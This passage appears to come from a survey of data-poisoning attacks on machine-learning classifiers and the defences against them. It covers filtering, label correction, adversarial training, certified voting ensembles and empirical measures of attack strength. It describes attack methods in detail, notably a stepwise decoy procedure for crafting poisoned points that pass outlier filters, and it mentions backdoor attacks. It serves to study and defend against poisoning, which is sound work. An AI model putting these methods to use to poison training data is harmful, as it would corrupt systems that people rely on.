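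The argument requires a convex loss and a filter that the attacker can't influence. It also relies on two approximations: that the loss on test data is close to the loss on clean training data, and that the filter doesn't discard clean points that matter. Because the calculation requires clean data, it can evaluate a defence in advance but can't certify a classifier whose training data may already be poisoned.

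Steinhardt and colleagues first combined the distance and slab filters and gave them the true class centres, which a real defender would not know. The bound was tight on images of the digits 1 and 7. Even with 30 percent poison, it guaranteed an error of at most 7 percent, and no attack they tried raised the error above 4 percent. The bound was also tight on the dog and fish images that Koh and Liang had attacked, where it guaranteed an error of at most 10 percent.

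On IMDB film reviews, the bound was loose, partly because it did not require word counts to be whole numbers. Still, 3 percent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The reviews have almost 90,000 word features, most of them irrelevant, and the two class centres lie close together, so the filters allow a wide range of poisoned points.

A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. With 30 percent poison, the attacker could shift the estimated centres and so rotate the slab, letting through points that the original filter would have removed. The error rose to 40 percent on the digits and 22 percent on the dogs and fish. The digits remained safe with up to 5 percent poison.

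### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past all five filters. They relied on two ideas.

The first is to put the poisoning points close together. This defeats the nearest-neighbour filter, as in the example with six copies. It also helps against the loss and SVD filters, because a classifier is more likely to fit a group of identical points than a lone one, and a group can shift the SVD filter's directions toward itself. Concentrating the poison need not weaken the attack. For a two-class SVM or logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that copies of just two points, one per class, can produce any classifier that the same amount of poison could produce in any arrangement. The proof assumes a fixed filter that permits a convex region for each class, and it allows fractional numbers of copies. If a defender deletes duplicates, the attacker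 can add a little noise to each copy.

The second idea is to build the filter into the search. A small amount of poison barely moves the class centres, so the attacker can work out in advance which region the distance and slab filters permit, and search only there. The loss filter is harder to plan for because it depends on the classifier that the poison produces. The most damaging of the three attacks handles this as follows:

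1. Train a *decoy* classifier on the clean data plus test examples with flipped labels, so that it makes many errors on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well.
2. Among the points that the filters permit and the decoy fits well, find the one with the highest loss under the current classifier.
3. Add this point to the poison, update the classifier and return to step 2.

The poison pulls the trained classifier toward the decoy. Because the decoy fits the poison, the poison has low loss and the loss filter is unlikely to remove it. On the Enron emails, an earlier version of the attack, which had no decoy, raised the classifier's error to only 10 percent when the loss filter was used.

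In the tests, the attacker added 3 percent poison and each filter discarded 5 percent of each class. The table gives the error against whichever filter limited the attack most:

| Data | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

The image results agree with the earlier bound. A filter's safety therefore depends heavily on the data, and we can infer little about spam from results on digits.

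The attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training algorithm, and could choose both features and labels. They did not know which filter the defender would use, so they aimed to pass all five. A person reading the planted emails might still have noticed them, because word counts need not correspond to a sensible message.

When the defender used a training loss the attacker did not expect, or unexpectedly stopped training early, the loss filter removed much more of the poison. The other filters did not benefit from these changes. With the distance filter, stronger regularisation raised the error, probably because a more constrained classifier could not fit both the poison and the clean data. Demontis and colleagues had found the opposite for attacks without a filter, so regularisation is not a dependable defence against poisoning.

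Koh and colleagues also tried adding test examples with flipped labels, which did much less damage than the points designed to pass the filters. Paudice's team found that label flips may be hard to detect with an outlier filter, but an attacker who can add only a few points does better by choosing the features too.

### Learning from a few confirmed poisons

A defender who has already found some poison can look for more of the same. *SAGE*, a method published in 2026, starts from 22 training images that an expert has checked: two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate data set converts every image to a feature vector. For each unchecked image, SAGE then computes

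p = Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ),

where sⱼ is the cosine similarity to checked image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ sets how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if p is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ = 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.7 to all 20 clean images. Then p is 0.57 and SAGE removes it. If the similarity to the poisons drops to 0.85, p falls to 0.41 and the image stays.

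The tests used targeted attacks that make faint changes to correctly labelled images. Each attack poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images. SAGE found at least 480 of these on average and removed 769 to 995 images in all, a third to a half of them clean. Gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of trials without a defence and in at most 5 percent (one trial in 20) with SAGE. SAGE was less effective against backdoor attacks, reducing their success rates from about 90 percent or more to between 13 and 46 percent.

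Accuracy was 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points lower than in undefended networks. The largest losses came in the gradient-matching tests, but filtering may not be the main cause. In the same tests, accuracy fell about as much with a nearest-neighbour defence that removed fewer than 0.5 percent of the images, so the defended networks may have been trained differently from the undefended ones.

SAGE's main assumption is that the defender can confirm two poisoned images from the attack in progress. This may be difficult, since professional inspectors in an earlier study missed more than 86 percent of poisons that alter features but keep the labels. SAGE also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble the confirmed ones. An attacker who knew this could make the poisons less alike, though they might then be less effective. The SAGE paper describes this strategy but leaves testing it to future work.

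### Correcting for flipped labels

Defences against label flips have to compare each label with the others. In another 2018 paper, Paudice's team proposed *label sanitisation*, which checks each training point against its nearest neighbours. If a large enough share of those neighbours have the other label, the defender relabels the point to match. This assumes that flipped labels are a minority in every neighbourhood, so an attacker can defeat it by flipping a whole cluster.

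An older approach leaves the labels alone and changes the SVM. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assume that each label has been flipped independently with the same probability μ. The SVM's dual problem contains the product yᵢyⱼ for every pair of training points. If either label might be wrong, the expected value of the true product is only s = (1 − 2μ)² times the observed one. The product of a label with itself is always 1. Putting these expected values into the dual changes its first term to

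½ s Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) + ½ (1 − s) Σᵢ αᵢ²K(xᵢ, xᵢ).

With μ = 0.1, s is 0.64. The second sum penalises large values of α. With an RBF kernel, one point with an α of 1 adds ten times as much to this sum as ten points with an α of 0.1 each. The corrected SVM therefore spreads its weight over more points, and each label matters less. However, the correction assumes that labels are flipped independently at random, which is not how a deliberate attacker flips them.

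### Training against simulated flips

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* presents FLORAL, which prepares an SVM for chosen flips by simulating them during training. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the training points by α, and take the 2k points with the largest values.
2. Flip the labels of k of these points at random. The other points keep the labels they had at the start.
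3. Take one gradient step on the dual problem with these labels, then project the result back onto that problem's constraints.

In symbols, step 3 is

α ← Proj(α − η(Qα − 1)), with Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where η is the step size and y holds the labels after the flips. The most influential labels keep changing, which is meant to stop the boundary from depending on a few of them. The designers prove that training settles down if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, but this does not guarantee any level of accuracy under attack.

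They compared FLORAL with the other label defences on two data sets. Moon is an artificial set with two features and 500 training points, where the attack flipped the points farthest from a linear classifier's boundary. For the IMDB reviews, the SVMs used features from the language model RoBERTa, and the attack flipped the labels that appeared most influential for that model. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data at the end of training:

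| Data | Labels flipped | Plain SVM | Noise-corrected SVM | Relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | None | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moon | 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moon | 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Moon | 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| Moon | 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| Moon | 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| IMDB | None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
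| IMDB | 25% | 88.9% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| IMDB | 40% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

The noise-corrected SVM was rarely better than the plain one, even though the researchers set its μ parameter to the true share of flipped labels. Relabelling did serious harm on IMDB when 40 percent of labels were flipped, probably because many points had neighbours with wrong labels. It also lost almost nine percentage points on clean Moon data with one kernel setting, but nothing with two others.

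FLORAL lost almost no accuracy on clean data and did clearly better than the plain SVM on the Moon dataset once 15 percent of the labels were flipped. It was more accurate with 15 percent of labels flipped than with 10 percent, so differences of about a point mean little. With another kernel setting and 25 percent of labels flipped, a clustering-based filter reached 74.4 percent accuracy, compared with 72.0 percent for FLORAL.

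On IMDB, FLORAL never beat the plain SVM by more than 0.6 points. RoBERTa's own accuracy fell to 77.2 percent when 40 percent of the labels were flipped, but a plain SVM on RoBERTa's features avoided most of that loss, so FLORAL's simulated attacks added little protection.

The FLORAL paper also reports higher accuracy than other defences under alfa and alfa-tilt, the label-flip searches by Xiao and colleagues. None of these attacks was designed against FLORAL. The attacker inside FLORAL's training loop knows the current α values, but the attacker who poisoned the data set chose which labels to flip before training, using a different classifier. An adaptive attacker would choose them by their effect on a classifier trained with FLORAL.

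*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* describes both filtering and adversarial training as heuristics that have failed under adaptive attacks. The tests by Koh and colleagues support this for filters. The other work the paper cites is about evasion and predates FLORAL, so it doesn't show how well FLORAL would hold up against an attacker who knew about the defense.

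## Can voting among classifiers guarantee a limit on poisoning damage?

Voting among classifiers can limit the damage from poisoning if each poisoned point affects only a few of the classifiers. Unlike filtering, it doesn't require identifying any of the poisoned points.

*Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2011) proposed bagging as a defence. The researchers treat poisoned points as outliers, whose influence bagging can reduce, especially if the defender resamples the most unusual points less often. If the defender cuts a point's chance of selection on each draw to a tenth of its usual value, the point appears in only about 10 percent of the resamples instead of 63 percent. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a web-based intrusion detector, and called the preliminary results "very promising".

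This defence is still a heuristic. Poisoned points that look ordinary, like those Koh and colleagues designed to pass filters, would keep full weight in the resampling. If a planted point appears in the training sets of 63 percent of the members, it could in principle sway a majority on its own.

### One poisoned point, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a guarantee by giving each training point to exactly one voter:

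1. Divide the training set into k separate parts.
2. Train one classifier on each part.
3. Give a new input the label that receives the most votes.

A point's content must determine which part it goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. If the assignment depended on the order or number of points, one planted point could move many others into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the points in each part and fix the random seed.

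An added or removed point then changes one part, and so at most one vote. If ties go to the leading label, the prediction is certain to survive

(votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up) / 2

such changes, rounded down. Suppose 100 classifiers split 70 to 30. Each poisoned point can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2. After 20 points the vote is 50 to 50 and the leader still wins. If ties went to the runner-up, the prediction would be certain to survive only 19. Altering a training point counts as two changes, because it removes one point and adds another, possibly in a different part. The same vote therefore survives ten altered points.

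The proof holds however the attacker chooses the poison, including in adaptive attacks. It also holds when the training data may already be poisoned, whereas the bound by Steinhardt and colleagues requires clean data. If the defender sees a 70–30 vote and at most 20 points were planted, training without those points would have produced the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, because the certificate only proves that the poison did not change it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such votes also protect against backdoors, as long as the attacker's pattern does not fool an ensemble trained on clean data.

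If the attacker can only flip labels, the defender can trust the images. Levine and Feizi therefore let each classifier learn features from all the images, without labels, but use labels only from its own part of the data. They also divide the images by their sorted order, ignoring labels, so a flip counts as one change. The table gives results for both versions. The last column is the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

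| Data and attack | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, points added or removed | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, points added or removed | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, points added or removed | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, points added or removed | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
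| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10, labels flipped | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Large certificates require many classifiers, because no certificate can exceed half the number of classifiers, but each classifier then learns from less data. On MNIST, 3,000 classifiers trained on about 20 images each were individually wrong half the time, yet their vote was right on 93.4 percent of images. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, going from 50 to 250 classifiers lowered both the accuracy and the median certificate. Nine changes are only 0.018 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set.

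Training also takes longer, but the time rises less than proportionally with the number of classifiers. The 1,200 MNIST classifiers took about 20 seconds each to train, or 6.6 hours in total on one graphics processor, and a defender can train them in parallel.

Without further assumptions, it may not be possible to improve much on partition aggregation. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the most poison any defence can tolerate is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of points needed to learn the task. If this is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its member classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

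### Other ways to divide the data

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a guarantee for bagging with small resamples. If the attacker alters r of n training points, a resample of k points contains none of them with probability (1 − r/n)ᵏ. The attacker can at most reverse the votes of the remaining resamples, so the prediction is safe as long as

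2·[1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ] < p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the leader's and runner-up's shares of the vote over all possible resamples. With 60,000 training points, resamples of 100 and a 70–30 vote, this allows 133 altered points. Jia and colleagues proved that no larger number is possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm. Since nobody can train on every resample, they estimate the shares from 1,000 classifiers, with 99.9 percent confidence that all the certificates for a test set are correct. On MNIST, they certified 91.1 percent of test images as correct despite 100 poisoned points.

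Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, point out that this small chance of error adds up as a deployed classifier receives new inputs. Their method, finite aggregation, has no such chance of error. It splits the data into kd small parts and trains kd classifiers, each on d of the parts, so that every part reaches d classifiers. One poisoned point can still affect 1/k of the votes, but the defender now knows which classifiers share each part. Suppose a part reaches five classifiers, three voting for the leading class and two for the runner-up. Poison in that part can narrow the gap only by switching the three votes for the leader, so the gap shrinks by at most 6 votes instead of the 10 assumed under partition aggregation. Using 1,600 classifiers instead of 50 raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified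 against ten changes from 46.4 to 50.3 percent, a modest gain for the extra training. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same.

Another approach keeps the training set whole and adds noise to its labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, flip each label with probability q, train a classifier, and predict the label that wins over all such random flips. This is randomised smoothing applied to the training labels instead of the input. They use linear classifiers fitted by least squares, whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels with weights that do not depend on those labels. They can therefore bound the winner's share p with a formula, without training on any noisy copies. For two classes, the prediction is safe against

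log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q)·log(q/(1 − q))]

flips, rounded down. If p = 0.999, this is 34 flips for q = 0.4 but only 1 for q = 0.1. More noise hides the attacker's flips better, but it also makes a share as high as 0.999 harder to reach. On 1,800 images of dogs and fish, at most 23 flips were enough to change more than 99 percent of an undefended model's predictions. Smoothing with q = 0.0001 certified 81.3 percent of the test images as correct against the same number of flips. On the digits 1 and 7, the defended classifier was 94.5 percent accurate without an attack, compared with 99.1 percent for an undefended network.

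None of these voting schemes protects against evasion, because changing a single feature of the test input could fool every classifier. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, therefore divide the features, rather than the training points, among the classifiers. Each changed feature can then affect at most one vote, whether the attacker changes it in the test input, the training set or both. This holds even if the attacker corrupts that feature in every training example, as someone who controls one sensor in a network could. The guarantee assumes clean training labels.

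Hammoudeh and Lowd also hold a run-off between the two leading labels, in which each classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. The run-off makes use of classifiers that preferred a third label. It raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. The best earlier method reached 10 pixels on both datasets and covered only evasion. Accuracy at these settings was 62.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 87.2 percent on MNIST. When each classifier received pixels spread evenly across the image, up to 15.6 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images were certified than when the pixels were divided at random.

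### Many predictions at once

Each certificate above covers a single prediction and assumes the attacker can use the whole budget against it. This suits decisions such as loan applications, where each person needs a guarantee, but it understates how well the ensemble resists an attack on its overall accuracy. Suppose an attacker can change either of two correct predictions but not both. Neither prediction has a certificate, but at least one will stay correct.

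In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) use an integer program to calculate the largest number of predictions that one poisoned training set can change. They also propose hash bagging, which replaces random resampling with a fixed rule that controls how many classifiers each point can influence. For a single poisoned point, certifying the test set as a whole improves little on certifying each image individually. Wang and colleagues found that partition aggregation with 50 classifiers certified 67.9 percent of CIFAR-10 images individually, while its accuracy on the whole test set could not fall below 68.8 percent.

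### Counting the flips each classifier needs

Partition aggregation assumes that one poisoned point can change any classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In the CIFAR-10 test with 50 classifiers and flipped labels, the median certificate was 25, the maximum under the k/2 limit, so the actual robustness may have been higher.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues remove this assumption for label flips in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, published in April 2026. Their method, EnsembleCert, works out how many flips it takes to change each classifier's vote to each other label, then finds the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. If every classifier in the 70–30 example needs three flips, the attacker still has to change 21 votes, which takes 63 flips. The prediction therefore holds against up to 62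 flips instead of 20.

The calculation is harder when the classifiers need different numbers of flips and there are more than two labels. To make a rival overtake the leader, the attacker can do one of three things with each classifier:

- Turn a classifier from the leader to the rival, which narrows the gap by 2.
- Turn a classifier from the leader to whichever other label takes the fewest flips, which narrows it by 1.
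- Turn a classifier from a third label to the rival, which also narrows it by 1.

For example, suppose label A has five votes, B has three and C has one, and A wins ties. To win, B must gain three votes relative to A. Changing a classifier's vote from A to B takes four flips, while changing one from A to C or from C to B takes one. B can win with the fewest flips, three, if two A classifiers change to C and the original C classifier changes to B. B then has four votes, A has three and C has two. Changing one A classifier to B and another to C would also let B win, but would take five flips.

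The task is to choose at most one change per classifier so that the total gain is large enough with as few flips as possible. This is a multiple-choice *knapsack problem*, a variant of the problem of packing a bag with the most valuable items that fit. It is easy to solve here because each change narrows the gap in votes by at most 2. A program can build up the answer one classifier at a time, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of classifiers.

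The program only has to check that a rival overtakes the leader, not that it beats every other label. If a third label came out on top, that label would have won with the same number of flips, so the minimum number of flips over all rivals stays the same. The certificate is one less than that minimum.

### From wide networks to a greedy count

EnsembleCert still needs to know how many flips turn each classifier. For neural networks, the calculation relies on a link to SVMs. As the layers of a network become infinitely wide, training it with a soft-margin loss gives the same predictions as training an SVM with a particular kernel, the *neural tangent kernel*:

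Q(x, x′) = the average of ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) over random starting weights.

Here f is the network's output, and the gradients are with respect to its weights. The kernel is large when a small training step on x would also change the output for x′ a lot.

An earlier method, LabelCert, used this link to certify networks. It combined the label flips with the SVM's optimality conditions in one mixed-integer program, but this is practical only for a few hundred training points. Mohgaonkar's team avoid the program in their method, ScaLabelCert, by choosing a small enough C. The condition is that, for every training point i,

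C · Σⱼ |Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1.

Training minimises the dual objective, whose slope with respect to αᵢ is

Σⱼ αⱼyᵢyⱼQ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1.

No α can exceed C, so under this condition the slope is never positive, whatever the labels are. Raising αᵢ therefore never makes the objective worse, and every α can go to its cap of C. (This SVM has no threshold b, so the α values do not have to balance between the classes.)

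With every α equal to C, the prediction for a test input t is the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢQ(xᵢ, t).

Each training point adds its label to the total, weighted by its similarity to t. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term and leaves the others unchanged. The attacker therefore does best by flipping labels in order of their contribution to the current prediction, largest first, until the flipped labels' original contributions exceed half of the original total.

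Suppose six training points contribute 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and −1 toward the current prediction, for a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the first lowers the total to 2 and the prediction holds. Flipping the second as well lowers the total to −4, which changes the prediction. The flipped contributions must add up to more than 5, half the total, so no single flip is enough. Finding the fewest flips is NP-complete for linear classifiers in general, but here the defender only has to sort the contributions.

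With more than two labels, the network computes a score for each one, and finding the fewest flips that make it predict one specific label is NP-hard again. ScaLabelCert therefore computes upper and lower bounds on that number, which were nearly equal in the tests. For a single network outside an ensemble, the fewest flips that change the prediction to any other label can still be computed exactly and quickly.

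The method also covers wide networks trained with a squared loss, which behave like kernel regression. Their score is again a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the features and the regularisation strength λ. The same greedy count therefore works without requiring a small C.

### Ten classifiers against a thousand

In one test on CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues divided the training set among wide networks with a squared loss and λ = 100. With 10 networks, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 label flips, while the older certificate could never have exceeded 5. With 1,000 networks, the median was 173, the same as when the certificate used no knowledge of the networks. The paper reports a 26.5 percent advantage for the smaller ensemble. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, the median fell from 356 flips with 12 networks to 82 with 1,200.

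Large ensembles lose their advantage because each member has so few training points that one label flip may be enough to change its vote. The exact count then equals the pessimistic one. Strong regularisation makes each network's vote harder to change, and dividing the data into many parts wastes this robustness. With λ = 0.01, the votes were easy to change, and the median certificate on CIFAR-10 grew almost in proportion to the number of networks, as Levine and Feizi's results suggest.

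Levine and Feizi's 1,000 classifiers had a median of 392 flips on the same data, well above 219, so the result does not show that ten partitions beat the best large ensemble. Their median is also stricter, because it counts misclassified images as failures, while Mohgaonkar's team take the median over correctly classified images only. The two ensembles used different classifiers, so the comparison with 173 shows the effect of partitioning for one type of network.

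In some tests, not dividing the data worked better. On the digits 1 and 7, a single wide network kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80 percent at a number of label flips where the best ensemble's accuracy had fallen to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single network trained with the soft-margin loss still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2 percent of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's largest ensemble cannot certify any beyond 500.

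Fewer networks also make the certificates faster to compute. On CIFAR-10, the average time per test image rose from about 5 seconds with 50 networks to almost two minutes with 500. Accuracy remained competitive in cross-validation, although choosing a small C could have lowered it.

All these certificates cover only attacks that change labels and nothing else, and they are exact only for infinitely wide networks. With high probability, a real network's output differs from the SVM's by at most an amount proportional to ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. Widening that layer from 1,000 units to 100,000 reduces this bound only about sixfold. The network in the CIFAR-10 tests had only one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so it computed a linear function of features that another network had learned without labels.

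EnsembleCert itself does not require infinite width. Mohgaonkar's team also combined it with a method that bounds how far poisoned labels can move the weights of an ordinary network during training. These bounds are looser and take a lot of computation, so the team tested only small ensembles of linear networks on CIFAR-10. EnsembleCert still certified substantially more predictions than the older certificate.

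## How much damage does poisoning do outside small experiments?

In the 2012 tests, a single planted image raised an SVM's error to 15–20 percent, but the SVM had only 100 training images and the attacker knew all of them. Real training sets are often thousands of times larger. The attacker may know little about them, and poisoned data may have to look plausible to be included. Under these conditions, attacks on overall accuracy usually do much less damage, though some data sets remain easy to poison. But a backdoor may need only a small number of poisoned examples, however large the training set is.

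### Why some data sets resist

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression. The attacker knew the training data and the algorithm, and added 3 percent poison with no filter to remove it. The attacks usually did about the same damage as each other on any one data set, but the damage varied enormously between data sets.

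Suya and colleagues explain the variation by three properties of the scores that a classifier trained on clean data assigns:

- The *separation* is the distance between the two classes' average scores.
- The *spread* is the standard deviation of the scores within each class.
- The *room for poison* is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted point can have.

The bound by Steinhardt's team suggests why these properties matter. Compact, well-separated classes keep the clean loss small, and tight constraints on the poison limit the loss it can add. If permitted points can score between −1 and 1, their hinge loss is at most 2, so 3 percent poison adds at most 0.06 to the bound. If they can score between −10 and 10, their hinge loss can reach 11, and the same amount of poison adds up to 0.33.

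Suya and colleagues also worked out the best possible attack on a simplified classifier for points on a line, with two bell-shaped classes of equal size and spread. The attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. This shifts the boundary or, if the poison is strong enough, makes the classifier learn the classes in reverse, which would turn an error of 2 percent into one of 98 percent.

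These are the results for linear SVMs on real data:

| Data | Error without poison | Increase with 3% poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room for poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Census income | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
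| Enron emails, borderline ones removed | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

High accuracy on clean data does not indicate that a classifier is hard to poison. Removing the 3 percent of emails closest to the boundary almost eliminated the SVM's errors but left it just as easy to poison. The census classifier made many errors before poisoning, and poisoning added few more. The two ratios predict the damage much better, although Suya and colleagues have shown only a correlation on a handful of data sets.

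A defender could try to limit the damage by raising these ratios. Filtering the Enron emails by distance and slab reduced the room for poison and raised the last ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, but poison still raised the error from 3.2 to 28.8 percent. Better features looked more promising. Suya's team trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks at different stages of training. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the damage fell. This defense assumes that nobody has poisoned the network that supplies the features.

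### How much accuracy do neural networks lose?

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that two older attacks became less effective as the training set grew. They tested the 2012 SVM attack and the back-gradient attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues on a training set of 1s and 7s, which they enlarged while keeping the poison at 3 percent.

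Their own attack trains a second network to turn ordinary training images into poisoned ones, keeping the correct labels. It uses the familiar gradient −M H⁻¹v to account for how the poison will change the victim model. Because it adjusts the second network's weights instead of individual images, it can generate thousands of poisoned images together. Against a convolutional network on the full MNIST data set, the attack took 75 hours, compared with 2,153 for the back-gradient attack, but it lowered the victim's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points.

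A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether the attacks were weak or the task was impossible. Suppose the attacker wants training to produce a particular set of weights w. Training can settle at w only if the gradients there cancel out. If the attacker adds ε poisoned points for every clean one, this requires

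g_clean(w) + ε · g_poison(w) = 0,

where each g is an average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

For logistic regression, Lu and colleagues take the product of both sides with w. A poisoned point then contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ), where t = y·w·x measures how well w fits the point. This value never falls below about −0.278, however extreme the point is, so the attacker needs

ε ≥ w·g_clean(w) / 0.278.

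If w·g_clean(w) is 0.139, for example, the attacker must add at least one poisoned point for every two clean ones to produce w. Linear regression with a squared loss has no such threshold, because the gradient from a single extreme point can be as large as the attacker wants.

Lu and colleagues then built an attack that adjusts the poisoned points until the gradients at w nearly cancel, without retraining the victim. They chose damaging targets by altering a trained network's weights directly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack cost when the attacker added 3 percent poison:

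| Victim and data | Accuracy without poison | Back-gradient attack | 2022 attack | 2023 attack | 2023 attack, pixel values kept within the clean range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 22.8 | 11.3 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | Too slow to run | 5.5 | 13.7 | Not given |

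The low figures from 2022 therefore came partly from a weak search. But about half of the new attack's strength on MNIST came from pixel values outside the range of the clean images, and a simple check would catch those values.

An attacker can also do a lot of damage without reaching the target weights. The weights chosen for ResNet-18 would have lowered accuracy by 21.7 points, and Lu and colleagues estimated that reaching them would take 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. (The proven minimum for ten classes is about a quarter of that.) With only 3 poisoned images per 100, the attack still caused well over half of that drop in accuracy.

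The 2023 paper also tested partition aggregation, Levine and Feizi's voting scheme, against 0.8 percent poison. On MNIST, poisoning lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 2.8 points without voting and 1.7 points with it. However, dividing the data among 1,200 networks lowered accuracy from 99.1 to 95.5 percent even without an attack. A single undefended network still reached 96.4 percent when poisoned.

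In all these tests, the attacker knew the victim's network design and clean training data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. Poison can transfer to unknown models, but it usually becomes somewhat less effective.

### Targeted attacks under common conditions

Attacks on single predictions also weakened when Schwarzschild and colleagues tested them under the same conditions. They recreated the original experiments for four attacks, two of them backdoor attacks, and measured success rates of 69 to 92 percent. But all four almost always failed on their shared benchmark when the victim trained a new network from scratch.

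Common training practices explain part of the drop. Many developers randomly flip and crop their training images, and this alone cut one attack's success rate from 92 to 51 percent and another's from 88 to 19 percent. The attacks also depended on the exact photo the attacker had planned for. When the researchers mirrored the target photo, the first attack succeeded only 7 percent of the time.

A newer attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in 85 percent of trials when the attacker had a copy of the victim's pretrained network, but in 8.5 percent when the victim used a different one. In these trials, the victim trained only the network's last layer on new data. The attack also succeeded against networks trained from scratch in 11 of 25 trials on TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, with only 250 altered images. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many published attacks pose no practical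 threat but that some recent ones are a cause for concern.

### Simple attacks in a 2026 test

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flips with backdoors on three common classifiers. They trained each on 8,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and poisoned 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training set.

Flipping 20 percent of the MNIST labels lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points for logistic regression, 5.0 points for a linear SVM and 0.8 points for a random forest. On Fashion-MNIST, the SVM lost the most, 6.6 points with 10 percent of the labels flipped, and the forest again lost less than a point.

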